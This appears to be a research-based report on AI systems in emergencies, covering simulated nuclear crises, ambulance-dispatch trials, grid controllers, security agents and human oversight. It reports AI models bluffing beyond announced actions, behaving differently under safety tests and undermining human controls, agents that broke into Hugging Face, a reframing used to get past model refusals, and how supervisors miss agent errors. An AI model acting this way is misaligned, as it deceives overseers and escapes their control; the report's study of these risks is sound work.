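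Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models at finding past cases that resemble a new business problem. People often overlooked useful comparisons but rarely misapplied one. The models found nearly all the useful comparisons, along with many that sounded coherent but did not fit. In an emergency, this weakness could lead a responder to mistake a faulty software update for a repeat of last year's malware.

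Having the model advise a person doesn't necessarily help either. Kanis and colleagues found that people working with a language model considered more aspects of a strategic problem, but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. Time pressure led people to consider fewer aspects and also did not improve their foresight.

The essay also proposes a "delegation ladder" with four tiers, which resemble the career of a human strategist. An AI system can supply information, recommend options, make recurring decisions within fixed limits, or shape the organisation's whole direction. The tiers measure how much discretion a system has, whatever kind of reasoning it uses. According to the essay, four conditions govern how far organisations will go:

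- They can score decisions often and credibly.
- They can contain or reverse mistakes.
- They can state what a good result is without inviting the system to game the measure.
- They can assign responsibility and audit the system.

Isolating one infected computer comes close to meeting these conditions because it happens often, technicians can check the result, and they can reconnect the machine. Choosing among the four regional plans is much further from meeting them. Such choices are rare, some of the harm is permanent, and people may reasonably disagree about how many hours of delay at South would justify a larger risk of a blackout. According to the essay, AI will probably gain discretion first where its performance is easiest to measure, so a hospital may automate many small isolations long before anyone knows whether the same system can plan for the region. The ladder is an untested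 framework, and its main precedent is automated trading, where firms had a clear measure of success.

### Simulated nuclear crises

War games provide much of the direct evidence on AI decisions in a crisis, because they involve opponents, bluffing and incomplete information. In an early war game, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of simulated nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear strikes were rare.

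In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

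In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Those errors are small compared with the whole scale but matter at its lower end, where only 95 points separate major conventional operations from nuclear posturing.

Claude did worse in games with a deadline, and GPT-5.2 did better. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had usually been restrained, and its opponents came to expect restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude held a commanding lead, read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a threat as weakness, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne acknowledges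 that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario's other details.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

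The game's software made war more likely. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the software would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. It never substituted a milder one. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 of these accidents. They produced two of the tournament's three strategic nuclear wars, and in both GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and Gemini had forecast a nuclear threat. Payne gives this game as an example of a catastrophic error in prediction, although Gemini's forecast was close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen.

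According to the same post, even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear strikes, or anything worse, in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with the 95% figure because a typical game contained about 30 actions. If each action had an independent 11% chance of being such a strike, about 97% of games would include at least one. The rate per action matters most to an official who asks a model for one recommendation, while the rate per game matters more to anyone who would leave a model in charge for a whole crisis.

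### Repeating and rewording the question

No one seems to have replicated Payne's tournament yet. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler format that allowed far more repetition. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about them, five times for each version of a question, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

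The models often answered the same prompt differently, and a model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is a strict measure, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would produce five matching answers only about 44% of the time. More worryingly, on 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once could not know this. Consistency does not imply restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

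Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied the language of a prompt in which a model advises the only nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. In one version, the country is already winning comfortably, so a strike is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 English runs and in none of 30 Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93%. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs regardless of language.

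### What a text game can show

In a simulated crisis, researchers can change one condition at a time and repeat the experiment, which they can't do in a real emergency. The results above are good evidence that deadlines and wording can affect a model's choices, but researchers can't reliably estimate from them how often the same model would recommend a strike, or cut off a hospital, in the real world.

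The rules of a game explain some of the aggression. Payne's games had a winner and a loser, and he describes the fictional states and victory conditions as deliberately artificial. Touchent told the model in his prompt that its leaders expected it to win and that launching would guarantee victory without retaliation. He presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. A fixed list of options can also leave out a sensible answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation.

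Payne's and Touchent's games have two sides, and the scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used involve one or two countries. The region, by contrast, has a power company, two hospitals, an ambulance service, a cloud provider and its other customers. Most of them want the emergency to end and disagree only about who should bear the losses. A model that never concedes anything in a nuclear stand-off might still be willing to ask the power company to wait half an hour, but none of the war games tests whether it would.

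A general in a war game knows that nobody will die, and may behave differently in a real emergency. This common objection to text games is weaker for AI, because an AI responder would receive much of a real emergency as text and data, just as it does in a simulation. If it cannot tell the two apart, its behaviour may carry over better than a human player's would, but if it can, a good test result could be falsely reassuring.

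### Strategic skill and deception

Being able to predict how people will react can also help a system mislead them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three requirements for strategic deception: awareness of one's situation, goal-directed behaviour, and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe and intend). A regional planner needs all three even to do its job honestly. If it can predict which report will persuade the duty manager to declare an emergency, it could also leave out facts that would dissuade her.

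Payne's games contain a mild form of this. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced in 70% of cases at middle levels of escalation and 60% at high levels. This shows that a record of honesty in small matters may not carry over to large ones, although the rules permitted bluffing against an opponent, so it is not evidence that Claude would deceive its owner. Hospitals would probably rely on a record from small matters when deciding whether to trust a responder.

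Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, classify the ways a model's strategic reasoning could serve aims that differ from its user's. Their seven categories include deception, behaving differently during safety tests, undermining human controls, and influencing the AI systems that will replace it. They tested 11 models on more than 1,000 scenarios and detected risky behaviour at rates from about 14% to 73%, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. If so, some of the improvement would not carry over to a real emergency.

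### Real skill or fluent imitation

Payne considers the models' play to be sophisticated strategic reasoning. The models assessed different opponents differently, adjusted their forecasts to an opponent's reputation, and treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold without detailed instruction about thresholds. On this view, a system that can reason this way with two nuclear powers has at least the beginnings of the abilities a regional planner needs.

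Others attribute such results to imitation. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an argument by the strategy scholar Teppo Felin that AI recombines patterns from the past, whereas strategy requires causal reasoning about the future. Payne himself thinks the models' strategic abilities probably come from human writing, including the literature on strategy. A model trained on many Cold War analyses could write convincingly about credibility and deterrence but be unable to apply either idea in an unfamiliar situation.

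Much of the evidence fits both views. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers, a quarter of those that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. That could be good strategic judgement or simple recall. Touchent's results look like evidence of imitation, since the situation was the same in both languages. But the Japanese reasoning often referred to moral costs, and a model could understand a game equally well in two languages while giving different weight to human lives. In that case its aims are unstable, and its planning ability may be fine. (An unstable aim is hardly less dangerous in a crisis.)

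The distinction may not matter much in routine emergencies, because a responder that imitates good practice will do well when an emergency resembles earlier ones. It matters when the emergency is new, and some tests could distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers could test whether a planner understands a problem by changing the story but keeping the structure. If the regional example were about warehouses, delivery trucks and a shared stock database, a planner that understood it would still delay the isolation. Researchers could also change one fact in the original story. If the nurses had already printed the medication lists, the best plan would be to isolate the machines at once and keep North open, for a total harm of 4. A system that mainly imitates will tend to give the answer that fits the familiar story. Researchers can tell a planning error from a change of values if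 they give the planner a fixed goal and score its plans against it.

Forecasts need a similar check. A model should at least predict better than the rule that each actor will repeat its last action, and it should detect when an actor's behaviour changes, which Claude failed to do with GPT-5.2. *Can AI Do Strategy?* recommends tests on real decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so that the answer cannot be in a model's training data.

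The closest test for an AI emergency planner would be a repeated exercise in which experienced staff run the hospitals, the power company and ambulance dispatch. The staff would see the planner's forecasts in only some of the runs. Researchers could check whether the planner had predicted the effect of its own warnings, and whether its plans led to less total harm than plans made by human emergency managers with the same information.

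## What happens when AI is used in real emergency work?

Researchers have run randomised trials in ambulance dispatch, where AI systems advise people who then make the decisions. A more accurate system does not always change what those people do. Disaster agencies use AI mainly to forecast hazards and assess damage. Software can directly operate the controls of electricity grids and computer networks, so an AI system there could act as well as advise.

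### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When a person's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from a caller's description, and can then talk the caller through CPR (chest compressions) until an ambulance arrives. Copenhagen's emergency service tested a machine-learning model that analysed live calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a set threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher handled every step after that, and could ignore the alert or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board.

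*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which dispatchers saw a model's alerts about suspected cardiac arrests on some calls but not others, chosen at random. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, and the analysis covered 654 calls in which the model suspected an arrest and a national registry later confirmed one. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With or without alerts, they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest and gave CPR instructions about equally often.

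Yet the model was the better detector. Across all 169,049 calls that it processed, it caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers caught 77.5%. Its weakness was false alarms. Only 1,110 of those calls were confirmed arrests, so a 2.6% error rate on all the others produced far more false alerts than correct ones:

correct alerts ≈ 0.85 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts ≈ 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366

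Fewer than one in five of the tool's alerts were correct, compared with more than half of the dispatchers' own suspicions. A dispatcher who has seen many false alerts has some reason to trust the caller's description over a new alert. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool also did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not check whether an alert was based on a telling phrase or on something insignificant.

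Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not following the alerts. The trial's design also left little room for improvement, because it counted only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 10-point difference the trial was designed to detect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the actual effect runs from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

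If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised, and increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. The extra responses may be worthwhile on a quiet night but not when every ambulance is busy.

The model is now old, and a newer one might produce fewer false alarms. If a newer model wrongly flagged only 0.4% of calls without a cardiac arrest, as the dispatchers did, and still caught 85% of arrests, it would produce about 670 false alerts instead of 4,366, and most of its alerts would be correct. Better accuracy would not prevent outages, however. The Copenhagen system was out of service so often that it missed a quarter of all calls, so dispatchers had to be able to work without it.

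### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

A newer Swedish trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), tested a different kind of advice for when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance was available. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the screen then marked the patient at highest predicted risk. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, and could send the ambulance to another patient.

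The model used 2,367 pieces of information, including the patient's age, answers to the nurses' standard questions, and words in the nurses' notes. It predicted four things, such as whether the ambulance crew would find something abnormal and whether the patient would need hospital admission, and combined the predictions into one score. The researchers judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score, a separate measure based on the crew's first readings of pulse, breathing and other vital signs. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst warning score, or if the warning scores were tied.

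| | Blomberg and colleagues | Spangler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Who gets the ambulance? |
| Cases analysed | 654 | 1,245 |
| Correct without the tool | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct with the tool | 93.1% | 68.3% |
| Correct if staff had always followed it | 100%, because the trial counted only arrests that the model flagged | 72.2% |

Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of the Swedish cases. Dispatchers without the tool beat chance by about 7 percentage points, and those with it by almost 13. The advice clearly influenced dispatchers, who sent the ambulance to the patient the model ranked highest in 80.9% of cases when they could see the ranking and in 54.0% when they could not.

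One plausible reason the Swedish staff followed their tool's advice, while the Danish staff mostly didn't change course, is that the Swedish tool helped with a decision staff already had to make. They were going to send the ambulance to someone anyway, so following the advice did not require an extra vehicle. In Copenhagen, an alert arrived in the middle of a call and called for a resource-intensive response that was usually unnecessary. Neither trial tested this explanation.

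The Swedish screen also showed whether the model's confidence in its recommendation was high or low. High-confidence recommendations identified the sickest patient in 78.5% of cases and low-confidence ones in 67.4%, but staff followed both about equally often. In a later calculation, using the model's choice when its confidence was high and the staff's choice when it was low would have been correct in 71.8% of cases, about the same as always following the model. On this measure, staff judgement did not noticeably improve on the model's recommendations even when the model's confidence was low.

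The evidence for the tool is weak by the usual standards. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. The result barely reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that using a different random seed to estimate missing vital signs can make it non-significant. Staff may also have repeated some comparisons in the hope of getting a recommendation. The tool seems to have cut the median time between comparing patients and sending the ambulance from 202 to 96 seconds, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

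### Better decisions and better outcomes

Neither trial established that patients did better. Even an accurate tool may not change decisions, or may change them without saving lives. In Sweden, the early warning score shows who was sickest when the crew arrived, but the sickest patient may recover just as well after a short wait.

In the Danish figures, the benefit shrinks between recognising an arrest and saving a life. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 69% of the arrests they recognised, so recognising 54 more would have led to about 37 more sets of instructions. If each set had raised the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points (an invented figure), three or four more of the 654 patients would have lived. A trial would need tens of thousands of patients to reliably detect a change that small.

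Evidence from cardiac care is a reason not to assume that faster help will save more lives. Many countries use smartphone systems to send trained or willing volunteers to a cardiac arrest before the ambulance arrives. In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced that a randomised trial of such volunteers in Denmark had found no improvement in 30-day survival. The trial did not test AI, but sending nearby volunteers had seemed as likely to save lives as an earlier alert does.

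Much of the newer research is further removed from patients. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* is based on 12 real emergency calls, for which researchers compared the dispatchers' CPR instructions with ones an AI system generated. This can show which instructions are better on paper, but no frightened caller had to follow the AI's. In Norway, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively evaluated a model for recognising strokes, so it also doesn't show how dispatchers would respond to the model.

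Two reviews point to too little testing of dispatch AI in real services. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* describes prospective tests of dispatch AI as uncommon, and the only randomised trial it mentions is the Danish one. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found that studies increasingly examine how AI, including language models, can support operational decisions. They call for tests in real services before dispatch centres adopt such tools routinely.

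### Forecasts and damage maps

In disaster management, AI usually does its work before anyone decides what to do. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an advisory report from European science academies to the European Commission, concludes that AI does best at well-defined tasks with plenty of data, especially in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. A small group of experts wrote the report in under six months. AI weather models can match or beat conventional ones for some events and run much faster. Image-recognition models can search satellite pictures for damaged buildings far more quickly than people can.

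An early forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. Civil protection agencies can move supplies or staff before a flood, and aid agencies can release money in advance under agreements that link payments to forecasts. People normally remain in charge of public warnings. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a preprint that reviews 198 studies, gives the example of hurricanes in the United States, where AI models produce forecasts automatically and human coordinators decide when and how to alert communities. Japan's earthquake warning system processes seismic data automatically because it has only seconds to issue an alert.

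Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the weather, but users of some other disaster tools, such as vulnerability rankings, have no later measurement to check them against. SAPEA describes two ways of ranking how vulnerable the communes of Burkina Faso are to disasters. One follows an established theory of which social conditions matter, and the other derives the ranking statistically from the data. With the same data, many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable by one method ranked among the least vulnerable by the other. An aid agency could therefore send help to quite different places depending on which method it chose.

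Even when a question has a correct answer, a model that is accurate in one place may be less accurate in another. For example, a damage-assessment model trained on one region's buildings gets worse in a region with different construction, or after a different type of disaster. Its confidence may also stay high when it is wrong. An emergency manager therefore needs to know how well the model has performed on local buildings, rather than rely on its average score elsewhere.

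A disaster can also disable the system responding to it. After the 2018 earthquake in Indonesia, damage to power and communications caused the automated response system to collapse, according to Liu and colleagues. Bad weather and short battery life kept drones from fully replacing traditional methods. During the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, radiation and interference caused communication failures that delayed the robots. Tests in which the network always works do not reveal such communication failures.

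Some automation acts physically. Liu and colleagues list medical drones among the systems tested in the field, and report that drones delivered defibrillators 2 to 8 minutes faster than ground transport. Delivery is a narrow task with a clear destination. Faster delivery also doesn't show that patients did better, since somebody still has to use the defibrillator.

### Agents in the command centre

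AI agents could take on more of the response by assembling information and proposing measures as an emergency unfolds. *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* (2025), an announcement by the American contractor Leidos, describes C2AI, a command system Leidos is developing with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The announcement uses an imagined gas explosion as its example, so its account of lives saved is the developer's prediction.

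In this scenario, one agent transcribes emergency calls and listens to responders' radios. An orchestrator passes the transcripts to another agent, which writes reports on the location and number of injuries. Other agents watch city cameras for smoke, crashes and collapsing buildings. A planning agent looks up the emergency service's written procedures, compares them with the vehicles available and proposes a response. The plan then goes to the incident commander to approve or revise.

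The agents therefore detect and diagnose problems and draft a decision, but the commander makes it. NVIDIA describes the system as helping a human commander make faster, better-informed decisions. Leidos' own story shows why the commander's approval might matter. A camera agent reports no visible fire in the damaged building. Seconds later, embers appear and the planning agent proposes sending a fire truck. The commander expects the fire to grow and adds another engine and a ladder truck. Moments later, the camera agent reports that the fire is spreading rapidly, with heat and smoke visible through five floors.

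In the story, the commander has the experience and time to improve the plan. A trial would have to measure how often real commanders make useful changes. It would also have to compare the total delay with that of ordinary practice, because the transcripts, alerts and draft plans give the commander more to read. An agent that writes an accurate report in two seconds saves little time if the commander doesn't read it for three minutes.

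### Training a controller for the grid

Grid operators already rely on simpler automation, such as relays that disconnect some customers when supply falls too far below demand. Developers train a learned controller in a simulator rather than writing its response to each situation. They use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn higher scores.

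Suppose two power lines supply a city, each carrying 70 megawatts and able to carry 100 safely. One fails, and the other now carries 140. The controller receives the state of the grid and has to remove 40 megawatts from the remaining line before that line fails too. The controller can start a generator inside the city or disconnect some customers. The simulator calculates what happens and gives a score.

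| Action | Result in the simulator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The second line fails and the city goes dark | −1,000 |
| Disconnect customers | 40 megawatts of demand lose power | −40 |
| Start the generator | Everyone keeps power at some extra cost | −8 |

Over thousands of simulated failures, the controller learns to start the generator. This is the right lesson if the simulator is right. Now suppose the real generator fails to start one time in twenty, and a failure leaves no time for another measure. The expected score is then

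0.95 × (−8) + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −57.6

Disconnecting customers would be better, as it is whenever the generator fails more than about 3.2% of the time. If the developers left generator failure out of the simulator, more training will only reinforce the controller's choice of the wrong action.

Rare combinations of failures are even harder to train for. A dangerous combination that occurs on one simulated day in 100,000 appears only about ten times in a million days of training. Developers can add more examples, but they have to know which combinations to add. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs of failed lines and over 166 million groups of three. Many are harmless, and finding the dangerous ones is a large part of the problem.

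The real grid also changes after an AI controller is trained. New solar farms change where electricity flows, and a heatwave can push demand beyond anything in the records. SAPEA explains that AI struggles with crises in general because they provide few examples and because relationships learned from past data may no longer hold. Both problems apply to the grid. SAPEA recommends building physical knowledge and cause-and-effect relationships into models, and combining them with other forecasting methods. A grid controller could, for instance, check each proposed action against a conventional power-flow calculation before taking it.

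Attackers create another difficulty because they choose which failures occur. Liu and colleagues note that a coordinated cyberattack cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers in Ukraine in December 2015. A controller trained only on storms and broken equipment has had no training on attacks that disable lines in the worst possible order or send it false readings.

Testing can reveal some of these weaknesses. If a controller gets through 3,000 independent simulated emergencies without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only for emergencies like the simulated ones. Before letting the controller operate switches on its own, a grid company could run it alongside its engineers, log what it would have done, and then have an engineer approve each action. This would show how its decisions compare with the engineers' on ordinary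 faults, though the company might wait years to see how it handles a regional blackout.

### Cyberattacks and software outages

Security teams, like dispatchers, have to pick out a few real emergencies from many signals. Leidos also has a partnership with Dropzone AI, which sells security agents. According to the trade news site ExecutiveBiz, these agents review alerts, collect background information and recommend responses. Dropzone AI says the agents handle routine investigations so that human analysts can concentrate on complex threats. By this account, the agents mainly diagnose. The companies also claim that the arrangement can improve response times and reduce fatigue.

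Such claims need a measure that includes the agents' mistakes. An organisation might get 10,000 security alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. An agent that detects 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless alerts would flag about 110 alerts a day, of which only 9 or 10 would be real attacks. If the agent only recommends isolating the affected computers, analysts can discard the roughly 100 mistaken suggestions, but if it isolates them itself, it will cut off about 100 healthy computers every day, some of which may run hospital equipment.

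The agent will also dismiss about one real attack every two days. The average time to deal with an alert will still fall sharply, because the agent closes thousands of harmless ones in minutes, so a manager who looked only at that average would see a great success. Tracking how far attackers got before anyone stopped them, and how much work the defenders' own measures interrupted, would be more informative.

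Repairing an outage requires more than sorting alerts, because the agent has to change a system that is already failing. It might read error logs, suspect a recent software update, restore the previous version and check whether the errors stop. Each step can go wrong. Suppose 40 hospital servers have crashed, and each sends 30 requests a second to a shared database while starting. If the database can handle only 400 requests a second and the agent restarts all the servers at once, the load reaches 1,200 and the database crashes too. Restarting 13 servers at a time would keep the load at 390.

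The agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion worked on a real incident, but only after the attack had ended, so the investigators could still correct a mistaken report. An agent that misdiagnosed a live outage might delete data or shut down a working server before anyone caught the mistake.

An operator can tell from its own log whether an agent repaired an outage or made it worse, if the log records which commands the agent issued, who approved them and what happened next. Comparing the average repair times of agents and engineers is less reliable, because a company may give its agents the simple outages and its engineers the difficult ones. The agents will then look faster even if they would have been slower on the same outage. A fair trial would randomly assign comparable outages to agents or engineers, or at least record the agent's proposed repair before an engineer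 begins.

### How much is advice and how much is action

In the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, people generally oversaw critical decisions, although some systems followed automated rules. Systems for delivering supplies acted on their own more than monitoring systems, which mostly informed people. Few working systems could learn during an emergency, and most systems that could were still prototypes. The autonomous regional responder would therefore go far beyond current practice as the review describes it.

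These systems require human approval more out of caution than because studies have measured its benefit. SAPEA found no evidence yet on what level of human control is adequate for different uses of AI in crises. The Swedish calculation suggests that approval may add little to one narrow choice between low-priority patients, but it would be rash to apply that result to a decision about which district loses electricity. Researchers could compare human approval, human veto and fully automatic action on the same task, starting with decisions that staff can easily reverse.

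The dispatch trials also took place in ordinary conditions. In Copenhagen, trained nurses and paramedics answered the phones, and the Swedish dispatchers left out cases in which distance or danger at the scene affected the choice. A regional disaster could bring hundreds of calls about the same event, with descriptions unlike those in the training data. False alarms would do the most harm then, because another patient might need the ambulance that was sent unnecessarily.

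## Can people overrule or stop the system during a crisis?

People can overrule an AI system in a crisis if they notice its mistake, understand the situation well enough to choose a better action, and act in time. In recent experiments with AI agents, people missed most of the mistakes that caused no visible failure. Stopping a system takes less judgement than correcting it, but the stop order has to reach every machine running the system, and some of the services it controls may be dangerous to interrupt. OpenAI received an alert about its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face but did not stop the test.

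### Why supervisors lose the ability to take over

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they still leave operators every task the designers don't know how to automate, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong.

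Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth actions, but one who has only watched for months may overshoot. She then cannot easily tell whether strange readings come from a fault in the plant or from her own last action. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over only when the plant is already behaving abnormally.

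A hospital's duty manager, woken at two in the morning by an AI responder during a malware attack, would also lack situation awareness, a running picture of what the system is doing and will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. The duty manager would need similar time, and the malware would keep spreading while she caught up.

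Asking operators to watch more carefully is not a realistic solution. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

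A computer that weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, is especially hard to check. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task when the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

People may also stop judging for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring has a similar effect, because people agree with a suggestion more often if they see it before forming their own view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies both findings to AI agents, whose users have to follow a large and varied stream of information while doing their own work. A responder that displays "isolate server 12" and asks for approval makes both biases more likely. The hospital could ask the technician for her own diagnosis first, though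 this would take more time.

Bainbridge's main remedy was for operators to practice, either by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of real failures.

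### Petrov and the Patriot crews

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed no incoming missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

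During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system trusted it when they should not have. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly did not get through. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system again mistook a jet for a missile.

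Petrov was not necessarily a better judge than the Patriot crews. He could check the satellite warning against ground radar, and he had to decide what to report, not whether to fire. The Patriot crews had little besides the system's own display, and if it was right, a missile was about to hit them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can see independently what is happening inside the loop. A hospital manager can't get that view from a responder's dashboard, but might get it by phoning the ward.

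Petrov's story also makes distrust look safer than it is, because the same decision would have been disastrous during a real attack. Suppose a responder makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A supervisor who catches half of the errors prevents 10 bad decisions, but if she also wrongly overrules 5% of the 980 correct ones, she spoils 49. Her supervision then does more good than harm only if the average error is at least about five times as harmful as an unnecessary veto. That is plausible when the error would cut off patient records and the veto leaves one computer connected for a few extra minutes, but less so when the malware is spreading quickly.

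### Experiments with people who supervise agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human approval by a company that sells an alternative to it. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's programming agent. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it had no dangerous effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

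Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed. If human and software errors had been independent, they would have caught about 16. These numbers are small, but they suggest that adding a tired human reviewer to an automated check may help less than the two separate success rates imply.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check would have blocked safe ones, which matters a great deal in a hospital. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

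In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied subtler mistakes. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each and had an agent write the code. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed an automatic check and came with a comment that pointed out the problem, and two passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

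Participants easily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the study had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so supervisors' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had checked properly. Programming experience seemed to help. Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

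Time spent on a task was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, which people have less time to do in a crisis.

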